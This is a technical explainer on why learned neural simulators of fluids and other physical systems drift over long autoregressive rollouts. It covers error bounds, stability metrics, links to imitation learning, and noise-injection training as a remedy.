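# Error accumulation in autoregressive neural rollouts: why learned simulators drift, and how far the remedies reach

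## What is an autoregressive rollout, and how is its usable length measured?

A learned simulator, also called a surrogate or emulator, is a neural network that takes the state of a system at one moment and outputs its state a short time later. Researchers build learned simulators of weather, climate, turbulent fluids and moving particles, mostly because conventional numerical solvers are slow. In *PDE-Refiner*, Lippe, Veeling and colleagues (2023) found that a fine-grid solver took 31 minutes to compute a set of test flows that a neural network produced in about four seconds.

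Each application of the network advances the simulation by one short step. To go further, the user feeds each output back in as the next input, hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting trajectory is called an autoregressive rollout, or rollout. Every step adds a small error, and every later step starts from a state that already contains it. After enough steps, the trajectory diverges from the true one, and in bad cases it no longer resembles a physical flow. Models that generate video frame by frame have the same problem.

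### States, steps and training

Take a fluid moving in a plane. Lay a grid of 64 by 64 cells over it and record the two components of velocity in each cell. The state u(t) is then a list of 8,192 numbers, and the learned simulator is a function F for which, approximately,

u(t + Δt) = F(u(t))

where Δt is a fixed time step.

The training data usually come from a numerical solver for a partial differential equation, which relates a field's rate of change in time to its variation in space. For a fluid, the equation gives the acceleration at each point from the velocities and pressures around it. The solver produces long trajectories, which the researcher cuts into pairs of consecutive states. In one-step training, an optimiser adjusts the network to minimise the difference between F(u(t)) and the true u(t + Δt), normally measured as mean squared error. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to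 Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) treats this as the standard objective and other training schemes as variations on it.

Every input in one-step training is a true state. In a rollout only the first one is:

û(Δt) = F(u(0)),  û(2Δt) = F(û(Δt)),  û(3Δt) = F(û(2Δt)), …

The hat marks a predicted state. Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states in the model's own rollout.

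Two network designs come up often. A U-Net applies small learned filters to the grid and to a series of coarser copies of it, then works back up to full resolution, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits the field into waves, multiplies their amplitudes by learned numbers and recombines the waves into a field. It typically keeps only the 12 to 20 longest waves in each direction, so its Fourier layers filter out fine detail. A diffusion model is a generative method that can use either network. The network learns to remove random noise from corrupted examples, and the model creates a new state by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

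### Two test systems

The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, or KS equation, describes a single quantity u along a line whose ends join up:

u_t + u u_x + u_xx + u_xxxx = 0

Subscripts denote derivatives in time t and position x. The u_xx term makes long waves grow, the u_xxxx term damps short ones, and u u_x transfers energy between them. The result is a pattern of ridges that keep merging and splitting. Some versions multiply the u_xxxx term by a viscosity ν. The equation is popular because it is hard to predict and takes little compute to solve. In the experiments here, each state has at most a few hundred numbers.

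Kolmogorov flow is a two-dimensional incompressible fluid under a steady, wave-shaped force:

∂u/∂t + ∇·(u⊗u) = ν∇²u − (1/ρ)∇p + f

Here u is velocity, p pressure, ρ density and ν viscosity. Lippe and colleagues use the force f = sin(4y)x̂ − 0.1u, which pushes neighbouring bands of fluid in opposite directions and adds a weak drag. With ν = 0.001, the flow is turbulent. They ran their solver on a 2048 by 2048 grid and then reduced the data to 64 by 64. The network therefore never receives the finest eddies as input, although those eddies influence the ones it has to predict.

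### Chaos and the two horizons

Both systems are chaotic in these settings, which means that two almost identical starting states separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of separation:

(difference at time t) ≈ e^(λt) × (difference at the start)

A positive λ means the system is chaotic. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. List, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured λ for the KS equation in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* by tracking a perturbation along a simulated trajectory. At each step they used the solver's derivative to find how much the perturbation stretched, then rescaled it to unit length. The average logarithm of the stretch factors, their estimate of λ, was 0.0804, which gives a Lyapunov time of 12.4.

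Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, give 57 steps for the same equation. Each of their steps covers 0.25 time units, compared with 1 in the first study, so 57 steps are about 14 time units and the two figures are closer than they look. The domain lengths also differ. A horizon given in steps therefore means little unless the step length is also given.

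Since any error grows in a chaotic system, no simulator with a nonzero error can follow the true trajectory indefinitely. A rollout's usable length can therefore be measured in two ways. The accurate horizon, which weather forecasters need, is how long the rollout stays within a stated threshold of the true trajectory. The stable horizon is how long it stays statistically realistic, whether or not it still matches the true trajectory. Climate modellers need the stable horizon because they have no use for the weather on one particular day decades ahead.

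Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, found that learned simulators stopped matching a numerical solver long before they became unstable. They ran both from the same starting states, for Kolmogorov flow and for a two-layer rotating fluid of the kind used to study oceans and atmospheres. The simulators' error rose over the first few hundred steps and then levelled off. Their flows still looked right by then, but were unrelated to the solver's flow at the same moment. Most of the rollouts became unstable only after some thousands of steps. In the paper's illustrated Kolmogorov example, instabilities became visible at around step 3,500 and dominated the flow by step 5,000.

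A model can have one horizon without the other. A program that ignores its input and draws random states from an archive of real flows would produce realistic states for as long as it ran, but its accurate horizon would be zero. (A check on how the flow changes from one step to the next would expose it.) Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, objects that in many published results researchers confuse this kind of success with forecasting. A surrogate may reproduce mean profiles and energy spectra and still have no skill at predicting what the system will do next. The opposite also occurs, when a rollout follows the large waves reasonably well although its smallest scales are already unphysical.

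### Measures

The most common measure of the accurate horizon is the time until correlation with the truth falls below 0.8. The Pearson correlation compares the predicted and true fields across all grid points. It is 1 when the patterns match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Lippe and colleagues average it over their test trajectories. A U-Net with one-step training kept a high correlation on the KS equation for about 75 seconds of simulated time, or 94 steps. On Kolmogorov flow, the U-Net lasted 9.7 time units and an FNO 6.5. A conventional solver on the same 64 by 64 grid lasted 2.8, so conventional solvers also lose the true trajectory. Correlation doesn't detect errors in amplitude, so a forecast with the right pattern at half the right strength still scores 1.

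Survival time is how long a rollout lasts before it crosses a failure threshold fixed in advance, so what it measures depends on the threshold. Bangera and Gupta use a version called valid prediction time, which is the first step at which the root-mean-square error exceeds half the standard deviation of the training data, and they take the median over test trajectories. This measures the accurate horizon. A limit on the total energy, or a check that all values are still finite, would relate to the stable horizon instead.

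VRMSE, the variance-scaled root-mean-square error, allows comparison between fields with different units:

VRMSE = √( mean of (û − u)² / variance of u )

A perfect forecast has a VRMSE of 0, and *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) points out that predicting the field's mean value everywhere gives 1. The formula also implies that two unrelated states with the same mean and variance score √2, or about 1.41. A realistic flow that no longer follows the true trajectory therefore scores worse than a constant field at the mean, and a late-rollout VRMSE somewhat above 1 is hard to interpret without other measures.

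Ohana and colleagues (2024) reported VRMSE for four baseline networks on *The Well*, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations. Averaged over steps 6 to 12, the lowest VRMSE of the four was above 1 on 7 of the 17 datasets. Later tuning of the same architectures improved on the published figures, in some cases by one or two orders of magnitude.

Researchers usually measure the stable horizon with the energy spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the field into waves, and their squared amplitudes show the energy at each wavenumber, the number of waves that fit across the domain. A realistic rollout has the same spectrum as the solver. Long-run statistics extend the comparison to averages, the distribution of values and the autocorrelation, which shows how quickly the field stops resembling its own past. The rollout should stay on the system's attractor, the set of states on which the true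 dynamics settle, and visit each part of it as often as the true system does. None of these statistics can show whether the predicted flow is correct at a given moment.

### What failure looks like

Phase error, where the right pattern sits in the wrong place or arrives at the wrong time, looks the mildest of the failures. For a single sine wave, a shift of a tenth of a wavelength lowers the correlation to 0.8, and a shift of a sixth raises VRMSE to 1. Neither shift changes the spectrum. Whether phase error matters depends on the use. Duraisamy gives the example of combustors, where the acoustic period is about a millisecond and a delay of a tenth of that can decide whether the model predicts a stable flame.

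Blurring is the loss of fine detail, which makes the field too smooth and shows up in the spectrum as missing energy at high wavenumbers. It is caused by the squared-error objective. When several next states are compatible with a coarse input, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, and averaging many sharp fields gives a smooth one. As Duraisamy stresses, a network that blurs in this way has found the optimum of its training objective, so better optimisation will not prevent the blurring.

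Slow bias is harder to spot. Suppose the true dynamics conserve some total I, such as mass or electric charge, while the learned simulator gives I(F(u)) = I(u) + ε(u). *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) describes how these errors can accumulate even when each ε is small. If ε were always positive and equal to one ten-thousandth of the starting total, the total would double in 10,000 steps, yet the error would hardly show in an ordinary one-step test. The paper also describes how a prediction with a small average error can contain patches of negative density that corrupt the forces and flows at later steps.

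Spurious fine-scale energy is the opposite of blurring. Duraisamy trained an FNO on the KS equation, whose true solutions have almost no energy at the highest wavenumbers because the fourth derivative damps them. The rollout kept a small, persistent amount of energy there. On one test trajectory, the energy was wrong on average by about 20% at wavenumbers 1 to 5 and about 7% at wavenumbers 6 to 15, but at wavenumbers 64 to 95 it was over a hundred million times too large. The excess was tiny in absolute terms, so it barely affected the squared error, but it did affect quantities that depend on gradients.

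Numerical blow-up comes last, when values grow without limit until the output is meaningless. Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* that a growing number of models are stable over long horizons, typically after an extensive search over training settings, but that even carefully tuned models can still blow up.

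### Why the one-step score is a poor guide

One of the KS models that Bangera and Gupta trained had a one-step error of 0.4%, yet its rollout crossed their failure threshold within four steps. Chaos does not explain this growth, because at the average Lyapunov rate an error grows by only about 7% in four steps. The study's networks are very small, with at most about 34,000 parameters, so this case may be extreme.

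Larger models show the same disconnect. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) reports median VRMSE for several models at one step and over rollouts. Its test problems include Rayleigh-Bénard convection (a fluid layer with a hot floor and a cold ceiling) and active matter (a suspension of self-propelled particles).

| Model | Parameters | Convection, one step | Convection, steps 1–20 | Active matter, one step | Active matter, steps 21–60 |
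|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | 1.2 billion | 0.0059 | 0.099 | 0.0057 | 1.25 |
| WaveLiT-9.5M | 9.5 million | 0.0065 | 1.44 | 0.0114 | 1.30 |
| Poseidon-L | 629 million | 0.0215 | 1.38 | 0.0214 | 1.30 |
| MPP-AViT-L | 409 million | 0.0264 | 0.41 | 0.0157 | 1.25 |
| DPOT-H | about 1 billion | 0.0288 | 3.49 | 0.0476 | 1.29 |

On convection, the errors of Walrus and WaveLiT-9.5M differ by 10% after one step and by a factor of more than 14 over the first 20 steps. MPP-AViT-L has four times the one-step error of WaveLiT-9.5M but less than a third of its rollout error. On active matter, the largest one-step error is eight times the smallest, but over steps 21 to 60 all five models have about the same error, and all of them do worse than predicting the field's mean would.

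Improving a model's one-step predictions can even shorten the time its rollout stays accurate. When Lippe and colleagues gave their KS model a second past state as input, its one-step predictions improved, but its high-correlation time fell from 75.4 to 61.7 seconds. A lower rollout error also doesn't prove that the individual steps are more accurate, because errors in different directions can partly cancel. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026), one U-Net had a lower rollout error than another from almost every starting state, although its single-step errors, measured from the states it had actually reached, added up to a larger total.

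Some of the mismatch comes from how people run the tests. In *The Well*, one-step tests start from moments sampled throughout a simulation, while rollouts always start at its beginning, where the physics may be easier or harder. Some flows also become smoother as they mix, so the rollout error falls at later steps even though the model hasn't improved.

The one-step score has a more basic limitation for predicting the stable horizon, because it tests the model only on true states, and blow-up happens on states that no true trajectory contains. Model size cannot replace a long test either. In the Kolmogorov experiments by Pedersen and colleagues, many rollouts of a network with half a million parameters stayed stable for much longer than those of a U-Net with 48 million. There is also no general theory to rely on yet, because rigorous results on rollout stability are largely confined to linear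 systems, as Ainslie and colleagues note.

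## Why does a model that is accurate for one step drift over many?

A rollout drifts because each step inherits the errors of earlier steps and may enlarge them, and because the model makes larger new errors once its inputs stop resembling the training data. The field has no agreed definition of error accumulation, as *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (2024) points out.

### How errors carry over from step to step

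Let u(n) be the true state after n steps and û(n) the model's state. The true dynamics G give u(n+1) = G(u(n)), and the model gives û(n+1) = F(û(n)). E(n) is the size of the difference between û(n) and u(n). To find how it changes in one step, add and subtract F(u(n)), the model's prediction from the true state:

û(n+1) − u(n+1) = [F(û(n)) − F(u(n))] + [F(u(n)) − G(u(n))]

The right-hand bracket is the model's one-step error on a true state, which one-step training minimises. Let ε be its largest size. The left-hand bracket is the old error after one more pass through the model. Limiting it takes an assumption, namely that F has a Lipschitz constant L: two inputs a distance d apart never produce outputs more than L × d apart. Then

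E(n+1) ≤ ε + L·E(n)

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs*, derive the bound this way, and several other recent papers contain a version of it. Since the rollout starts from the truth, E(0) = 0. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Summing the series gives

E(n) ≤ ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1)

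or simply nε when L = 1. With ε = 0.001, the bound takes these values:

| L | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 | 0.013 | 2.6 | 346 |

When L is below 1, each step shrinks the old errors while adding a new one, and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here 0.02. When L is 1.05, the bound doubles about every 14 steps. Halving the one-step error then delays any given level of error by only about 14 steps, whereas with L = 1 it doubles the usable time. After ten steps the three cases still look similar, so a short test is weak evidence of how a long rollout will behave.

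A value of 1.05 is realistic. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie and colleagues computed the Jacobian of trained KS models, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. L is at least as large as the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue. Two networks that output the next state directly had growth rates corresponding to eigenvalues of about 1.05 and 1.06 per step of 0.001 time units. The KS equation amplifies errors by a factor of about 1.0001 over the same step. The networks therefore amplified errors at roughly 500 times the rate of the physics, and their rollouts diverged from the true trajectory within a few tens to a few hundred steps, a small fraction of a Lyapunov time.

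So L is a property of the network, and a bad network can have a much larger L than the system it imitates. It can't have a much smaller one if the model is accurate and the system chaotic, because chaos sets a lower bound on L, as Sankaran and colleagues note. L can also differ between quantities in the same simulation. In *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System*, Etienam, Yang and colleagues (2026) modelled an oil field over 30 time steps covering about nine years. They put L near 1 for pressure and at about 1.15 for gas saturation, the share of the pore space that gas fills. With one-step training, R² (the share of the true variation that the model reproduces) fell to 0.72 for pressure and 0.38 for gas saturation.

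*PDE-JEPA* (2026) compared two predictors of a fluid's vorticity, both working on a compressed representation of the flow. One had a 3% to 5% higher one-step error on all three test sets, but its long rollouts were more accurate on the two sets that differed from the training data. It also amplified small perturbations much less on those two sets. Across 480 starting states, the rank correlation between amplification and final error was about 0.81.

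### Why the bound may be loose

The formula gives the largest error possible under its assumptions, and the actual error may be far smaller. L describes the worst pair of states and the direction in which the model stretches differences most. Real errors usually point partly in other directions, where the model may shrink them. Ainslie and colleagues found two networks with nearly identical largest eigenvalues but visibly different errors, partly for this reason. (Eigenvalues can mislead the other way too, since some networks amplify errors strongly for a few steps even when every eigenvalue is below 1.)

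The derivation also adds the sizes of the errors as if they all pointed the same way. If L = 1, a constant bias does reach the bound, but when each step's error has an independent random direction, the typical error after 100 steps is √100 × 0.001 = 0.01, a tenth of the bound.

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) found such a bias in a simulation of a collapsing star, described in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*. They replaced the routine that couples neutrinos to matter with a neural network and left the rest of the simulation conventional. In one run, an automatic check sent nearly all grid cells back to the exact routine. The run never crashed, but the density drifted linearly and was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps, or about 0.003% per step.

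Growth rates also change over time. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into the actions of simulated robot arms on twelve tasks and tracked how the errors grew. Most of the growth came early, so a rate fitted to a short window could substantially overestimate growth over a longer one. The formula also sets no upper limit on growth. In a system whose values stay within a fixed range, the error levels off once the two trajectories are unrelated, so the 346 in the table could not occur.

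Ainslie and colleagues tested the formula on two dozen networks of a type whose eigenvalues lie very close to 1. They predicted the error after ten steps, using the measured one-step error for ε and the largest eigenvalue for L, and the predictions agreed closely with the measured errors. But with L = 1.0002, the factor multiplying ε after ten steps is 10.009, barely more than the 10 that addition alone would give, so the result confirms that one-step errors add up but hardly tests amplification.

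### Leaving the training distribution

So far ε has been the error on true states, but only the first input of a rollout is a true state. To bring out what this changes, add and subtract G(û(n)) instead, the state that would really follow the model's current one:

û(n+1) − u(n+1) = [F(û(n)) − G(û(n))] + [G(û(n)) − G(u(n))]

*Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) uses this version. Here the true dynamics amplify the error, and the one-step error is the error on the model's own state, an error that one-step training never measured. Both equations are exact, so they describe the same drift. The difficulty in the earlier equation is that L has to hold between a true state and a state that may lie far from any training example.

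Suppose the true dynamics neither amplify nor damp errors. Let the model's one-step error be 0.001 on true states, and let that error grow by 0.05 for each unit of distance from the true state. Then E(n+1) ≤ 0.001 + 0.05·E(n) + E(n), which is the earlier recurrence with L = 1.05. The bound after 100 steps is again 2.6, even though the true dynamics do not amplify errors and the error measured in a one-step test would be only 0.001.

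Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022) make the same point in terms of distributions in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*. Let p_k be the distribution of true states at step k. One-step training minimises the average loss over inputs drawn from p_k. Applying F to these inputs produces outputs that follow a new distribution, called the pushforward of p_k under F. This differs from p_(k+1), the distribution of true states at the next step, because training never removes all of the model's error. From the second step onwards, the model therefore works on inputs from a distribution it did not train on, and every further step pushes the distribution forward again. The paper describes the result as overfitting to the one-step training distribution.

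Etienam and colleagues connect this to the recurrence by measuring the gap between the true and predicted distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the states of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Pairing each predicted state with the true state from the same start shows that this distance is at most ε(L^n − 1)/(L − 1), the same bound as before.

However, the gap between distributions can be much smaller than the trajectory error. Even after a rollout diverges from the true trajectory, the model's inputs still resemble its training data as long as the states remain realistic. This would explain the long stable horizons that Pedersen and colleagues observed. The stable horizon ends when the states no longer resemble the training data.

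In the collapsing-star simulation, Thümmler and Kuroda found that states in the network's run were 73 times as far from their nearest neighbours in the real data as real states were from each other. Entropy reached 62, against a maximum of 7.8 in the data. Even after training on a larger dataset of 2.3 million real records, the run still crashed after about 100 steps, because no real trajectory contained the states the network was reaching. This case is extreme because the network was one component inside a stiff solver (one in which some processes are much faster than others), where small mistakes quickly produce impossible values.

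### How to tell the two causes apart

Amplification and distribution shift are separate causes of drift. Amplification would cause drift even if the model were equally accurate on every state, while distribution shift can cause it even if the true dynamics damp errors. They also need different remedies, since making the model more accurate on true states does not improve its accuracy on states outside the data.

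One way to separate them is to perturb a true state u by a realistic amount d, of about the size and shape of the errors in the model's own rollouts. The researcher then runs one step of the model and one step of the solver from both u and u + d, and compares the outputs:

- The difference between F(u + d) and F(u), divided by the size of d, is the model's amplification.
- The difference between G(u + d) and G(u), divided by the size of d, is the amplification in the true dynamics.
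- The difference between F(u + d) and G(u + d) is the model's new error on an imperfect state.

If the new error stays close to ε, the drift comes from carrying old errors forward. If it is much larger, the model has left the range where its training applies. The shape of d matters because random noise may point in directions that the model's errors never take. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) similarly measures the error introduced at each step on true trajectories separately from how strongly errors are amplified, and concludes that the two together determine long-run behaviour.

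The other test restarts the model from the true state in the middle of a rollout. If its one-step error drops back to the usual level, the error had grown because the inputs were unfamiliar, not because the physics had become harder to predict. The test requires a true state, and taking an exact step from a wrong state is not enough. Thümmler and Kuroda inserted one step of the exact routine after every 50 network steps, and the simulation still crashed at about step 557, as it had without the correction. By then the drift had spread through the whole state, and a single exact step only advanced that wrong state.

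Their results also show that, among fourteen networks, neither the one-step error nor the factor by which the error was amplified over several steps reliably predicted how long the simulation ran before failing. This seems to conflict with the strong correlation in *PDE-JEPA*. A plausible explanation is that the fluid rollouts stayed close enough to the data for amplification to decide the outcome, while the star simulation moved so far from the data that behaviour near it no longer mattered.

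### The bound from imitation learning

Robotics researchers described this problem well before learned simulators became common. In imitation learning, a learner observes an expert, such as a human driver, and trains to choose the expert's action in each state. It then acts alone, and its own actions determine which states it reaches. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

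learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most ε. After that mistake, the learner may be in states it never trained on and may choose wrongly for the rest of the run, up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if a mistake had no effect on later steps. Some problems come fairly close to the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example whose formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for these numbers.

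The growth is quadratic and not exponential because no single step can cost more than 1. The recurrence for simulators contains no such cap.

Ross and colleagues also introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which changes the states on which the learner trains. The learner first trains on the expert's own trajectories. It then acts, and the expert labels every state it visited with the correct action. The learner adds these examples to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) satisfies

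learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u does not grow with T, the bound no longer grows with the square of T.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to label any state the learner reaches. Mistakes must be recoverable, since otherwise u can be as large as T, and DAgger gains nothing. Some available policy must do well on the collected states, or ε_N will be large. The training method must also be "no-regret", which means its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss to establish this, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

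### When compounding is mild and when it is exponential

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a learner can sometimes avoid quadratic growth without consulting the expert again. It has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same policy at every step, the learner's shortfall in total reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the horizon, and it does not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range. The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy.

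That last condition may matter most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors did grow strongly with the horizon, and suggests that this happens mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert, and less because it has too little data. Learned simulators often have the same limitation, since a network cannot predict the next state exactly when its coarse grid leaves out eddies that affect that state.

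Continuous actions make error accumulation worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the expert is smooth and the system is stable, so that disturbances die out by themselves. The proof constructs two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert behaviour that stabilises one destabilises the other, so any smooth policy the learner adopts fails on at least one of them. In a simulation of the paper's stable but difficult example, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

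The theorem covers imitators that are smooth, use only the current state and have no randomness that depends on the state. It does not apply if the expert's data are spread widely enough. For unstable systems, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth.

Two papers give conditions under which errors grow more slowly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can compound as 2^H over H steps, but that they grow polynomially if the learner predicts actions from states a fixed fraction of the horizon in the past. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that errors grow linearly when the expert's system is stable and the learned policy meets a smoothness condition.

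Most learned simulators resemble the unfavourable case. Their outputs are continuous, and the network is typically a deterministic function of the current state. Their data probably aren't well spread either, since true trajectories settle on the attractor and provide almost no samples away from it. But these theorems concern controllers acting on a system with unknown dynamics, so they are only suggestive for simulators.

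### Where the analogy fails

In imitation learning, the learner chooses only the action, and the environment determines the next state. A badly steered car ends up on the verge, but that state is still physically possible, and an expert can say which way to turn. A learned simulator predicts the entire next state, and nothing ensures that the state is possible. If the predicted fluid has negative density somewhere, no correct next state exists.

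A numerical solver can sometimes serve as the expert. Thümmler and Kuroda tried this by collecting the states their network visited, labelling them with the exact routine and retraining. Over four rounds, the number of steps before the simulation crashed went from 102 to 150, 116, 286 and 163. Keeping the best model from each round and giving recent states more weight raised this to 557, but the simulation still crashed. They also had to discard about 7,000 of 78,000 records because the routine had returned non-finite values. When they kept those records, the retrained model crashed at step two.

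Many projects cannot restart the source of their training data from a predicted state. A solver needs a complete state, and a coarse prediction lacks the fine scales. For models trained on weather observations, the data came from the real atmosphere, which nobody can restart from a prediction.

The usual substitute is to take the target from the recorded trajectory. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) mentions an early method of this kind, Data as Demonstrator, which trains a predictor to correct its own errors at each step. The model is given its own state û(n) and trained to output the true u(n+1), whereas the true dynamics would take û(n) to G(û(n)). The two targets differ by G(û(n)) − G(u(n)), which is the existing error carried forward one step by the true dynamics. While that error is small, the recorded target is nearly right,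 and training on it teaches the model to return to realistic states. In a chaotic system, the discrepancy grows with every step of the rollout until the target is unrelated to the state the model is predicting from.

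## What does adding noise to the training inputs achieve?

Noise injection adds random numbers to the true input state during training and keeps the true next state as the target. As in Data as Demonstrator, the model learns to return from slightly wrong states to the recorded trajectory, but here the errors are artificial, so training needs no rollouts and almost no extra computation.

### The procedure

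The best-known version of this technique comes from graph network simulators, which represent a material as points linked to their neighbours. The network passes information along the links for several rounds, then outputs a prediction for each point. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) trained such a model, called GNS, on water, sand and a viscous material called goop. GNS takes each particle's last five velocities among its inputs and predicts the particle's acceleration, which a fixed rule turns into the next velocity and position.

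Before each training step, they draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 for each of the five input velocities. For scale, the container is about 1 unit wide. The noise accumulates as a random walk, so the first velocity receives one random number, the second the sum of two, and so on. By the fifth velocity, the standard deviation is √5 × 0.0003, or about 0.0007. This imitates a rollout, where later states contain more error. They also shift the input positions to match the noisy velocities.

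When noise is added to the input, the training target has to change as well. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for MeshGraphNets, a model that works on the meshes engineers use for solids, cloth and fluids. A point moves from 2 to 3 in one step, so its velocity is 1. If noise shifts the input to 2.1, the target velocity becomes 0.9, so the point still lands on 3. With the original target it would land on 3.1, and the model would learn to carry the error forward.

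When the model outputs an acceleration, that single value cannot correct both position and velocity. Suppose a point is at 1.4, 2 and 3 in three consecutive steps, and noise moves the middle position to 2.1. An acceleration of 0.2 then takes the point to 3, but with a velocity of 0.9 instead of 1. An acceleration of 0.3 gives the right velocity but the wrong position, 3.1. GNS corrects the velocity, and Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found that correcting the position instead gave worse results. For cloth, Pfaff and colleagues got the best performance from a weighted average of the two accelerations, with 10% of the weight on the one that corrects position. In this example, that average would be 0.29.

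Pfaff and colleagues chose the noise scale by trying values around the model's one-step error, two for each factor of ten. The table compares the chosen scales with the one-step errors of the finished models, in each dataset's own units.

| Dataset | Noise scale | One-step error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, fixed mesh | 0.001 | 0.00108 | 0.9 |
| Flag, changing mesh | 0.003 | 0.00157 | 1.9 |
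| Cloth and sphere | 0.001 | 0.00029 | 3.4 |
| Flow around a cylinder | 0.02 | 0.00234 | 8.5 |
| Deforming plate | 0.003 | 0.00025 | 12 |
| Air around a wing (momentum) | 10 | 0.314 | 32 |

In most cases the noise is several times larger than the one-step error. Similarly, in GNS the noise on the latest velocity is about twelve times the typical one-step error on goop. This makes sense if the noise has to represent errors built up over many steps.

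### Why noise stabilises a rollout

Let η be the noise, with independent entries of variance σ², and let y be the true next state. For small noise, F(u + η) ≈ F(u) + Jη, where J is the Jacobian of F at u. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

expected loss ≈ ‖F(u) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. The cross term vanishes because the noise has zero mean. (The approximation also leaves out a term with the second derivatives of F, which is small if the model fits the data well.) Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty on how strongly the output responds to the input. The penalty flattens the map and tends to lower the amplification that makes old errors grow.

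Adjusting the target matters because F is the whole step from one state to the next, while many networks output only the change from the current state. If the target for that change is not adjusted, the penalty applies only to the change, and training pushes F towards passing errors on at their original size.

A system with a single number shows what the penalty costs. Let the true dynamics be x' = a·x, let the inputs have variance 1, and fit the model x' = b·x. The expected loss is then exactly

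(b − a)² + σ²b²

which is smallest at b = a/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.1, b = a/1.01. If a = 1, the true system keeps its value forever, but the model loses about 1% per step, and after 100 steps the signal has fallen to 37%. An error in the starting state also falls to 37%, because the model has no way of telling an error from a real difference between states.

If imperfect training without noise had given b = 1.005, the rollout would grow by 65% in 100 steps and more than 20,000-fold in 2,000. Adding the noise divides b by 1.01, which gives 0.995, so the rollout fades instead of blowing up. Fading is also unrealistic, so the noise has to be small. With σ = 0.01, the signal for a = 1 would still be at 99% of its initial size after 100 steps.

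Real states contain many related numbers, which makes noise less harmful than this example suggests. Suppose 100 grid points always share the same value and each receives independent noise with σ = 0.1. The model can average them, which reduces the noise variance by a factor of 100, and the signal again keeps 99% of its size after 100 steps. But an error of 1 at a single point shrinks to about 0.01 in one step. Many neighbouring points also move together in a large eddy, so a network can preserve the eddy while removing isolated errors.

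Training with noise makes the model damp weak components of the state more than strong ones. In the linear case with a = 1, the best model multiplies each independent component by s²/(s² + σ²) at every step, where s is the component's standard deviation and σ is the noise's. A component no stronger than the noise therefore loses at least half its amplitude per step. The finest scales of a flow are often the weakest, so too much noise is likely to blur them.

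The penalty also causes a problem in chaotic systems, because it favours a map that shrinks small differences, while the true dynamics amplify them. The model therefore has to give up some accuracy for stability, even when it has enough capacity to learn the dynamics exactly.

### What the ablations found

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues varied only the noise scale on goop. More noise made the one-step predictions less accurate, but the rollout error was lowest at an intermediate scale, as the linear example would suggest. The noise scale was one of five settings that substantially affected performance, whereas the size of the network's layers had little effect above a modest minimum.

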